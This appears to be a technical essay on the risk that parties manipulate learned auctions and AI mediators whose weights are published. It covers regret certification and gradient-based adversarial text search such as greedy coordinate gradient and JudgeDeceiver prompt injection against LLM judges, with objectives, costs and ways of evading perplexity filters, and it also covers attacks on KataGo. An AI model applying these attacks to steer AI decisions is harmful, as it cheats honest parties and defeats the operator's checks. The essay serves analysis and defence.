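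The better search first tries about 1,000 bids for each item while keeping truthful bids on the others. It then uses the best single-item false bids, separately and combined, as starting points for gradient ascent. For RegretFormer, it also needed 240 random starting points. On ALGnet, with five bidders and ten items, the search took 1.19 hours for 10,000 test auctions, compared with 216.9 hours for a brute-force search that found about the same regret. A bidder cheating in one auction would therefore need, on average, less than half a second of computing instead of about 78 seconds.

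*Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), the paper that introduced ALGnet, trains a second network to predict the best lie for any set of valuations, so the designer doesn't have to start each search from scratch. A bidder who takes part often could use the published weights to train a similar predictor and reuse it in every auction.

### Certified bounds on regret

To rule out a better lie, the designer needs an upper bound on regret. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) obtained one in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* by running a mixed-integer programming solver on the network. Such a solver optimises over continuous and whole-number variables together and can prove that its answer is the best possible.

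This works for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. If *x* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the solver can represent the output *y* exactly with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-\delta).$$

These conditions force *y* to equal *x* when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. The solver then maximises one bidder's utility over every bid that bidder could make, discarding whole regions of bids once it has proved that they contain nothing better than the best bid found so far.

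Curry and colleagues had to alter RegretNet to make this possible. RegretNet uses softmax, which turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, and they replaced it with sparsemax, a similar function made of straight-line pieces. RegretNet also sets each payment as a fraction of the reported value of what the bidder wins, so that honest bidders never lose money. This requires multiplying variables together, which slows the solver. When they removed this feature and instead trained the network to avoid overcharging, the average solving time with one bidder and two items fell from 7.2 seconds to 0.034 seconds. The auction then overcharged bidders in about 5.5% of cases, though only by tiny amounts.

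In most of their tests, gradient search found only about 60 to 80% of the certified regret on average. Certified regret was usually below 0.02, but a few sets of valuations had regret of about 0.1. The largest auction they tried had three bidders and three items. The slowest had two bidders and three items, and averaged 161 seconds for each bidder and set of valuations.

Each certificate covers every lie that one bidder could tell, but only for the one set of true valuations that was checked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned mechanisms, explains that honesty is hard to verify because it has to hold over a continuous range of valuations. The solver could also help a manipulator. It has to find the best bid to prove that no bid does better than a certain amount, so a participant with the weights and the other bids could use it to compute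 the best lie.

### Auctions that are honest by design

Some learned auctions avoid the problem by making false bids useless. In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a network gives each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids. The auction then picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their own bid. A false bid can't change the bidder's menu, so it can only make the auction pick a worse option for them.

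Two bidders may pick the same item, so GemNet penalises such clashes in training and then uses a solver to adjust prices at a grid of valuations. It leaves a safety margin at each point, based on how quickly the network's output can change, so that no clash can occur between points either. Wang and colleagues applied it to auctions with up to eight bidders and ten items, and it raised slightly less revenue than RegretNet. *BundleFlow* (2025) learns menus that make honest reporting optimal for a single bidder who may value combinations of items in complicated ways, but extending it to several bidders in GemNet's way would need an impractically large grid.

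*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) shows how to get an exact guarantee that honest bidding is optimal in single-item auctions. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so the price doesn't depend on the winning bid. Honesty is then optimal as long as raising a winning bid never makes it lose. The solver searches all possible bids by all bidders for a violation of this condition, so if there is none, the guarantee covers the entire auction. If it finds one, the designers can retrain the network or have the auction raise the winner's price enough to remove the violation.

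For two bidders, revenue averaged 0.26% below an upper bound that no auction can quite reach if bidders gain nothing by lying. A version of RegretNet modified to meet that condition fell 2.7% short. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the auctions had at most five bidders.

Outsiders can sometimes use an auction's revenue to detect that it rewards lying, without searching for a profitable lie. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) computes certified upper limits on the revenue of any honest auction, meaning one where no bidder can gain by lying, in a given setting. If a learned auction raises more than the limit from honest bids, some bidder must be able to gain by lying. Measured against these limits, GemNet's auctions are close to the best possible, while RegretNet's revenue overstates what an honest auction could raise.

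### Mediators that accept only a few numbers

When each participant reports a single number, an operator can often check every possible combination of reports before publishing the weights. If a neural network split the budget between the two departments and accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, there would be 10,201 (101²) possible pairs of reports. The operator could run the network on all of them and calculate the regret exactly. A manipulator who studied the published weights could then find only weaknesses that the operator had already had a chance to fix.

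This depends on the reports being short as well as numerical. You et al. point out that the number of possible bids grows exponentially with the number of items. With 1,000 possible values for each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ bids to choose from, and the operator must again rely on searches or special designs.

A designer who knows the regret can't always remove it without large losses. Auctions can use payments to make honesty worthwhile, but many mediators can't charge anyone. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that, without payments, no rule can both make honesty every participant's best strategy and always achieve the highest product of utilities. The best rule they know of that ensures honesty withholds some of the resources and guarantees each participant only about 37% of what proportional fairness would give them. Their own network wastes less but leaves some regret.

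The auction results also don't cover disobedience, because an auction carries out its own decision. To certify a mediator that only gives advice, the solver would also have to consider plans for disobeying. In Chicken, a driver who may hear "yield" or "go" has only four plans for responding, so the operator would have four cases to check for each false report. With ten possible recommendations and ten possible actions, there would be ten billion plans, but the operator could avoid listing them by finding the best response to each recommendation separately.

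## Finding text that steers a mediator that reads language

A department that has reported a need of 50 can try 55 and see whether its share of the budget rises. A participant who writes to a mediator in words can't adjust the message gradually like this, because text consists of separate tokens. The participant can replace "urgent" with "serious", but can't move a tenth of the way from one word to the other. Gradients can still help the participant find text that steers the mediator, but only as a rough guide to which tokens to try.

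### Why text has no small steps

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The model's output changes smoothly with these numbers, so anyone with the weights can compute a gradient for them. But a small step along the gradient produces a list of numbers that isn't the embedding of any token.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested attacks without this restriction by feeding OpenAI's o1 models "soft tokens", which are invented embeddings tuned by following the gradient. With no limit on their size, the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and adding more of them quickly brought the success rate close to 100%. Even a participant who has the weights can't submit soft tokens through a text box, because the operator's copy of the model looks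 up the embeddings itself.

So the participant has to search among real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token in a 20-token text, and finding the exact effect of each change means running the model again. Automatic searches had little success until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called greedy coordinate gradient.

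### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues designed the method for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The same method can search for text that produces any chosen output, including a recommendation.

Suppose a participant wants the model to produce the recommendation *y*, which consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_H. Let *x*(δ) be the full prompt when the participant's report contains the steering text δ. The search tries to minimise the loss

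$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) \;=\; -\log P\big(y \mid x(\delta)\big) \;=\; -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log P\big(y_h \mid x(\delta),\, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}\big).$$

The loss is 4.6 when the desired recommendation has a probability of 1%, 0.69 when it has a probability of 50%, and zero when it is certain. Starting from 20 placeholder tokens, the method repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position.
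2. Use the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement would lower the loss, and shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Pick 512 replacements at random from the shortlists, run the model on each, and calculate the exact loss.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss.

The estimate in step 2 treats the loss as a straight line. If *e*ₐ and *e*ᵥ are the embeddings of tokens *a* and *v*, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position *i*, then replacing *a* with *v* at that position changes the loss by about

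$$(e_v - e_a) \cdot g_i .$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives a rough estimate for all million replacements. The formula predates the method, and *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used a version of it to choose tokens. The paper notes that the top-ranked token might not be the best, so its attack tried 50 candidates at each position.

AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, picks one position in advance at each step and only considers replacements there. Zou and colleagues consider replacements at every position at once. With the same number of evaluations, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% when the goal was to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produce an exact string.

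A standard run has 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations. Checking every single-token replacement exactly would take about 2,000 times as many.

### A toy example with four tokens

Suppose a language model decides which driver crosses the bridge first, and driver 1 can add two tokens to a report. The vocabulary has four invented tokens, and each one's embedding is a single number: *blip* is 0, *dax* is 1, *fep* is 2 and *wug* is 3. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers for the first and second tokens, the model sends driver 1 first with probability

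$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = -2 + 2.5\,x_1 - x_1^2 + 0.6\,x_2 .$$

Driver 1 starts with "blip blip", which gives a probability of 12% and a loss of 2.13. There are six possible replacements:

| Replacement | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wug* in first position | −6.61 | +1.40 | 3% |
| *fep* in first position | −4.40 | −0.81 | 27% |
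| *dax* in first position | −2.20 | −1.15 | 38% |
| *wug* in second position | −1.59 | −1.33 | 45% |
| *fep* in second position | −1.06 | −0.96 | 31% |
| *dax* in second position | −0.53 | −0.51 | 20% |

*Wug* is the worst replacement and the only one that lowers driver 1's chances, but the gradient ranks it first. The gradient predicts that *wug* will reduce the loss by 6.61, which is impossible because the loss is only 2.13 and can't fall below zero.

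Exact evaluation corrects the mistake. Suppose driver 1 shortlists the two highest-ranked tokens for each position and runs the model on all four replacements. The lowest loss comes from *wug* in second position, so driver 1 keeps "blip wug". The next round puts *fep* in first position, which raises the probability to 69%. In the third round the gradient at that position has changed sign and ranks *blip* above *dax*, but the exact losses favour *dax*. Driver 1 ends with "dax wug" and a probability of 79%, the highest of all 16 pairs. (The shortlist had left out *dax* in the first round, although it was the second-best replacement available.)

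*TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes this kind of error to the ranking formula, which mixes the direction of a replacement with its distance, so a token can rank first just because its embedding is far away. *Wug* is the farthest from *blip*, and a straight-line estimate of a curve is unreliable over that distance.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that a single candidate per step would be enough if the gradient accurately predicted the effect of replacements. Most layers of a language model add a correction to the numbers they receive. To improve the prediction, Li and colleagues halved the part of the gradient that passes through these corrections. The share of attacks that produced the exact target text from Llama-2-7B rose from 54% to 72%.

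*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which text replacement to keep.

### Adapting the search to mediation

A participant in mediation writes only part of what the model reads, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak usually writes the whole request. The participant may also have to submit their text without knowing what the others have written.

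Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, dealt with the same difficulty when they attacked language models that choose the best of several answers. Their attacker controls one answer and knows the judge's prompt, but doesn't know the rival answers or the order in which the answers will appear. The researchers used another language model to generate plausible rival answers, then searched for text that would win against these in every position.

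A participant could adapt this to mediation as follows. Let *r*ᵢ be the participant's honest report and let $r_{-i}^{(m)}$ be the *m*th of *M* simulated sets of reports from everyone else. The participant's report can appear in any of *J* places in the prompt. When it is in place *j*, the full prompt is *x*ⱼ and the desired recommendation is *y*ⱼ, which might be "Party A goes first" in one place and "Party B goes first" in another. The participant then looks for the text δ that minimises

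$$\frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} -\log P\Big(y_j \;\Big|\; x_j\big(r_i \oplus \delta,\; r_{-i}^{(m)}\big)\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{PPL}(\delta),$$

where ⊕ means adding text to the report. The first part is the average loss over simulated reports and places. The second part is the perplexity of the steering text,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\delta) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\log P(\delta_k \mid \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{k-1})\Big),$$

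for a text of ℓ tokens. Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, as in ordinary prose, and high for gibberish. The number λ sets how much the participant cares about sounding natural, which matters if a person or a filter checks the reports.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, including the perplexity term lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. But the example they print still reads very oddly, so a low λ might not fool a human reader. They also gave extra weight to the token that names the winner, because the rest of the sentence is much the same whoever wins. Removing this extra weight weakened the attack more than removing any other part of the objective.

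#### The cost of not knowing the other reports

With ten simulated sets of reports and two possible places, the participant has to evaluate each candidate on 20 prompts. This increases a standard run from 256,000 evaluations to about five million. Zou and colleagues reduce the work by starting with one prompt and adding another only when the text succeeds on all the prompts so far.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how much computing time this kind of generality takes. They planted text in the emails, files and messages that an AI agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, a search for text aimed at one known task took about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A search for text that had to work across 18 combinations of tasks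 took 21.9 hours.

Participants submit characters, which the operator's software then splits into tokens, possibly not in the way the search assumed. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any replacement whose tokens changed when they converted them to text and back.

#### Loss and payoff

Minimising the average loss does not always maximise the participant's expected payoff. Suppose one text gives the desired recommendation a 50% chance against each of two simulated rivals, and another gives it a 95% chance against the first and 10% against the second. The second text succeeds slightly more often, 52.5% of the time on average, but its average loss is 1.18, compared with 0.69 for the first, because the logarithmic loss rises steeply as success becomes unlikely. A participant with the weights can avoid this problem by saving several good texts from the search and computing the expected payoff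 of each. As with numerical bids, the best one gives only a lower bound on regret.

In another respect, the loss suits mediation better than jailbreaking. Jailbreakers usually aim for an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" and hope that the rest follows. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) points out that a model may produce the opening and then refuse anyway. A recommendation is short enough for the loss to cover all of it, at least if the model answers immediately. The model also hasn't been trained to refuse either party, and in a close case an honest report might already have a 45% chance of success.

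### What the weights add

A participant who has the weights can compute exact gradients and the probability of every possible output. They can also run as many private trials as their computers allow, with no log or rate limit.

The gradients may be the least important of these advantages. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a search that picks replacement tokens at random and keeps whichever gives the lowest loss. With 250,000 evaluations and 20 tokens, it succeeded against Llama-2-7B 42% of the time, compared with 45% for greedy coordinate gradient, a difference within the margin of error. In tests on Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues changed only how the search proposed tokens. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-based ones about 25%.

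These comparisons are with the original 2023 method, and gradients might regain their advantage if used better. The random searches also relied on output probabilities for hundreds of thousands of trials, which are much easier to get with the weights. If an operator showed participants the probabilities but allowed each 100 queries a day, 256,000 evaluations would take one participant seven years. The operator would also have a record of 256,000 nearly identical reports. With published weights, the operator may see nothing until the participant submits the finished text.

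Participants can also test candidate texts privately before using them. Nurlanov and colleagues changed the loss to make the model match the target from its first token, and tested a varied selection of candidates from the whole search. Their success rate with a single attempt rose from 42% to 78%, which matters to a participant who can submit only one report.

Participants can also use the weights to run other kinds of attack in private. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a language model that repeatedly rewrote the text after reading the agent's responses did better than greedy coordinate gradient. This method didn't require the agent's weights, but it did require testing drafts on the agent.

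### What can defeat the search

A participant who has the weights may still fail to find effective text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defences using several methods, but it calls gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

#### An unknown prompt

The loss depends on everything the model reads, including the operator's standing instructions. Shi and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows these instructions. A participant who doesn't could write several plausible versions and average the loss over them, as with other people's reports. This multiplies the computation again, and the text may still fail if the real instructions are unlike all the guesses.

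#### Random sampling

At temperature zero, a language model always chooses the most probable token. If the recommendation depends on one token, text that raises its probability from 49% to 51% changes the outcome. If the model instead samples according to the probabilities, the same text raises the participant's chance of getting the recommendation they want by only two percentage points. Sampling gives little protection against text that raises the probability to 99%, and it harms honest participants, because a model that puts a 90% probability on the right recommendation will give the wrong one a tenth of the time.

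Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, show that randomness can also help attackers. Most attacks target the single output the model would give at temperature zero, and adding repeated sampling raised their success rates by up to 37%. But the attacker in this study needs only one harmful answer out of many, so a participant in mediation gets the same benefit only if the operator lets them ask again when they dislike the recommendation.

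#### An unstable search

Greedy coordinate gradient can get stuck on a text that no single token replacement improves, even though changing two tokens together would help. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that sometimes accepts a slightly worse replacement to try to avoid this. It did about as well as the original when a language model judged whether the answers were really harmful.

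Hofer and colleagues attribute their poor results with gradient-based attacks to unstable optimisation. In their comparison on Qwen3-4B, these attacks succeeded about 25% of the time on average, but for about half of the task combinations, at least one of four runs succeeded. A participant can run the search several times and keep the best text, so an average success rate can make a published mediator look safer than it is.

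#### Long reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. If *z* is the working, the probability of the desired recommendation is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z),$$

where the sum covers every text that the model might write. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. A participant could estimate it by having the model reason through each candidate several times. With 20 samples of 1,000 tokens each, a standard run would require the model to write about five billion tokens. That is a lot for a dispute between neighbours, though perhaps not for one between large companies.

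*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) considered it infeasible to include 1,000 or more tokens of reasoning in the search, so it targeted the start of the reasoning instead. In their soft-token experiments, Zaremba and colleagues sampled some reasoning from the model, then tuned the soft tokens to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, more likely. Giving the model more time to think reduced the attack's success rate in nearly all their tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well. Ordinary text gives an attacker much less control than soft tokens do. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) also found that open reasoning models generally resisted prompt injection better when they reasoned for longer.

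Tan and colleagues ran greedy coordinate gradient directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The attack produced harmful answers for 4% of ordinary harmful requests and 12% of harmful coding requests. On the ordinary requests, it succeeded 63% of the time against a model with half a billion weights and 40% of the time against one with a billion. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to reasoning, because GPT-OSS-20B is also far larger. The search also used only 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the standard number of evaluations.

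In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed stronger search methods that succeeded up to 80% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that judges whether messages are safe. The best of more than 30 existing methods succeeded 48% of the time. The model's task is fairly close to a mediator's, since it reads text from an interested party and gives a short verdict. An operator who tests a mediator only with the 2023 method could therefore greatly underestimate what a participant with the weights can find.

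## Experiments in which attackers used the weights

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers released the weights of a purpose-built AI mediator and let participants attack it for their own gain. Recent experiments with AI mediators have other aims. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), language models and inexperienced humans mediated a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller. The experiment tested whether the models were better than the humans at calming the parties and whether they could help them find trade-offs. The mediators could see the preferences each side had entered, so a party might have gained by entering false ones, but the experiment did not test this. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) also puts a language model in a neutral role, where it must work out each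 side's interests from a short conversation.

The closest evidence comes from attacks on language models that choose between competing answers, and on AI systems that play games. Some attackers computed gradients from a language model's weights, while those who beat the Go program KataGo only ran its network and looked at the output.

### Winning against unknown rivals

Researchers call a language model a judge when it picks the best of several answers to a question. Shi and colleagues designed JudgeDeceiver for an attacker who has the judge's weights but can't see the other answers or know how many there will be. The attacker therefore develops the attack using simulated answers.

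To simulate the rivals, Shi and colleagues wrote one instruction asking for a short, accurate answer and had GPT-4 reword it several times. They then had GPT-3.5 answer the question with each version of the instruction, which produced a varied set of answers. The search then minimised a weighted sum of three losses.

Shi and colleagues removed each loss in turn to measure its contribution, using one question and Mistral-7B as the judge. Mistral-7B chose the attacker's answer 1% of the time without steering text and 97% of the time with text from the full search.

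| Loss | What lowers it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A higher probability of the whole sentence declaring the attacker's answer the winner | 87% |
| Enhancement | A higher probability of the one token that names the answer, such as "B" | 84% |
| Perplexity | Steering text that is easier to predict, and so looks more natural | 98% |

The main test in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, used 20 questions. For each question, the attacker's poor answer competed against 50 good answers written by ten language models. Without an attack, the judges chose correctly between 86% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the judge and the set of questions.

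| Text added to the poor answer | Success against OpenChat-3.5 | Success against Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten praise for the answer | about 10% | about 20% |
| Text from ordinary greedy coordinate gradient | about 30% | about 40% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 88–89% | 91–93% |

Greedy coordinate gradient and JudgeDeceiver both used the judge's gradients, so access to the weights alone can't explain the difference in their results. Shi and colleagues attribute JudgeDeceiver's advantage to their choice of loss functions and to optimizing the attack against simulated rival answers for each question. A participant who downloaded a mediator's weights and ran a standard attack program might therefore do much worse than one who also anticipated what the other parties would say.

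Judges often favour an answer because of its position, and some of the weaker attacks seem to have succeeded mainly when the attacker's answer was already in the favoured position. On one set of questions, the handwritten praise won 18.8% of comparisons judged by Mistral-7B but won from both positions in only 0.2%. JudgeDeceiver won from both positions in 79–87% of cases across the two judges.

The latest version of the paper, from March 2025, has stronger results. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges and defenses against them, reports that this version tested four open-weight judges and had average success rates of 89–99%, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten text. Shi and colleagues also ran case studies in which the judge ranked search results, gave feedback for training another model, or chose a software tool. They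 tried three ways of detecting the steering text and found all of them insufficient.

In the first version, text found by searching with sets of four answers, including the attacker's, succeeded at least 98% of the time against sets of up to four, but only 79% of the time against sets of five. Searching with sets of five raised the success rate to at least 99%. A participant who isn't sure how many others will submit reports is therefore better off assuming a high number, although this makes the search slower.

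Every attack method succeeded more easily on one question where Mistral-7B chose the poor answer half the time without any attack. Disputes that reach a mediator may often be similarly close, because people are less likely to need help with an obvious case.

### Attacking the verdict or the reasons for it

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, attacked two small judges with three billion weights each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct. The judges compared pairs of answers from a public collection of human judgments, and the attacker added text to the answer that was meant to lose.

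Let *x* be the question, *a* the preferred answer and *b* the attacker's answer. The verdict attack looked for text δ that maximised the lead of *b* over *a*:

$$P(\text{B} \mid x, a, b \oplus \delta) - P(\text{A} \mid x, a, b \oplus \delta).$$

The reasoning attack also tried to influence the explanation *j* that the judge writes. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a list of favourable words such as "coherent" and $\mathcal{N}$ a list of unfavourable ones such as "incorrect", it maximised

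$$\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} P(t \in j) \;-\; \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} P(t \in j) \;+\; P(\text{B}),$$

where every probability depends on the question, both answers and the added text. Both attacks used greedy coordinate gradient. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge changed its verdict to the attacker's answer.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
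| Successful steering text with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten instruction to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Verdict attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

In the control tests, adding random text almost never changed the verdict, so the attacks did not work just by adding clutter. Shuffling the attack tokens removed most of the effect, so the order the search had found mattered.

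JudgeDeceiver did far worse here than in Shi and colleagues' own tests. Maloyan and colleagues describe it as a method that uses universal templates and doesn't need a new search for each case, but Shi and colleagues ran a separate search for each question. The low figures therefore probably understate what JudgeDeceiver can do.

On the other hand, 31% may be too high for a participant who doesn't know where their report will appear in the prompt, because Maloyan and colleagues didn't swap the order of the answers. Shi and colleagues did. On one set of questions, text from ordinary greedy coordinate gradient won 38% of comparisons, but it won from both positions in 8.6%. If a mediator always put the complainant's statement first, the attacker would know the position in advance.

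The reasoning attack succeeded about half as often as the verdict attack, but it could still appeal to a participant because a mediator will usually have to explain its recommendation to the losing side. An explanation that praises the winning report looks less suspicious than a verdict that contradicts the reasons given for it. Maloyan and colleagues counted only changed verdicts, so it isn't known whether people would have found the explanations convincing.

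### Stronger handwritten attacks

More recent research suggests that handwritten text can be much more effective than these baselines. In their review of 45 papers, Al Masoud and colleagues describe RobustJudge, a 2025 project that tested 15 attacks on 12 judges. One attack combined several handwritten tricks, such as telling the model to ignore what came before and adding a fake completed answer. It succeeded every time against OpenChat-3.5, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The tasks differed from those in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But JudgeDeceiver also beat OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B about 90% of the time, and having the weights may add little against models this easy to fool.

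The same project found that changing the judge's prompt could alter the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Judges were also more vulnerable on tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic, where the quality of an answer depends less on its wording. Mediation is probably closer to translation, because a judge cannot check how much an apology is worth in the way it can check a calculation.

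*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that judges that score each text separately are much easier to fool than judges that compare texts. In some cases, a short phrase made the judge give the maximum score regardless of the rest of the text. Al Masoud and colleagues explain that it is harder for a universal phrase to work in a comparison, because it has to work for whichever of the two texts contains it. A mediator that rated the strength of each party's claim separately would have the same weakness as a scoring judge.

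Some attackers can change a judge's weights instead of only reading them. In another experiment from the survey, attackers who supplied a judge with tampered weights raised their average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. This attack could affect an operator who builds a mediator from a model someone else trained, whether or not the operator publishes the mediator's weights.

These judges give their verdict after one reading, but a mediator might hear an objection before it decides. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) describes a way to search for steering text that can still work after a debate. The attacker has the weights of one model in a group and simulates a debate between that model and a stubborn version of it, which disagrees whenever the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The search combines the gradients from every turn of the debate,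 giving more weight to the early turns because early responses tend to determine the outcome. A party to a dispute could use a mediator's weights in the same way to search for text that works despite the other side's likely objections.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat KataGo nearly every time, although those opponents lose to human amateurs.

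Wang and colleagues gave the attacker what they call gray-box access. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position and get its output, but couldn't read the weights or compute gradients. The attack also assumed that KataGo would not change while it was under way. Anyone who can run a private copy of a program has gray-box access, so publishing a mediator's weights gives participants at least as much.

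The attacking program learned by playing many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. Before each move, it simulated possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the first attack never won again. When they repeated the training, the attacking program found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

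The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even with ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, an unprotected KataGo lost 72% of games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect its mistake until one move before it lost the ring.

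The attacker made only legal moves, so KataGo had no forbidden input to reject. A party in a long mediation might similarly use a series of acceptable messages to lead the mediator into a situation it misjudges. However, training the attack took a lot of computing, equivalent to 2,223 days on an Nvidia V100 chip, or about 14% of what KataGo's own training took.

Not every attacker needs these resources. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring strategy by studying the program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many people who had used KataGo since 2019 had discovered the weakness. People who only want to use a mediator may therefore miss weaknesses that a determined attacker can find and teach to others.

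### Attempts to harden KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and added two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design was causing the problem. The attackers had the same access as before, without weights or gradients, and beat all three defences.

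| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. To a human player, the variations were only slightly different and no harder to deal with, but what KataGo had learned about one kind of ring did not carry over well to another. The 91% attack was new. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training this attack took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

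The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version used less than 5% of that version's computing, but its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

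An operator can train a mediator against every known attack before publishing its weights, but participants can then look for a new attack against a model that no longer changes. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. An operator could use this approach for a mediator only if they kept publishing new weights or stopped running the version that participants had downloaded.

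### How much internal access helped

The Go experiments don't show how much more an attacker could have achieved with the weights. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related question by comparing attackers that could see their target's internals with attackers that couldn't.

In a simulated football game, the target controlled one team and the attacker the other. Black-box attackers saw only the pitch. Other attackers also saw the target's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes on the way to a decision, as the target chose its move. None of the attackers used gradients from the target. Against 20 different targets, the attackers that saw activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million, and were still ahead at the end.

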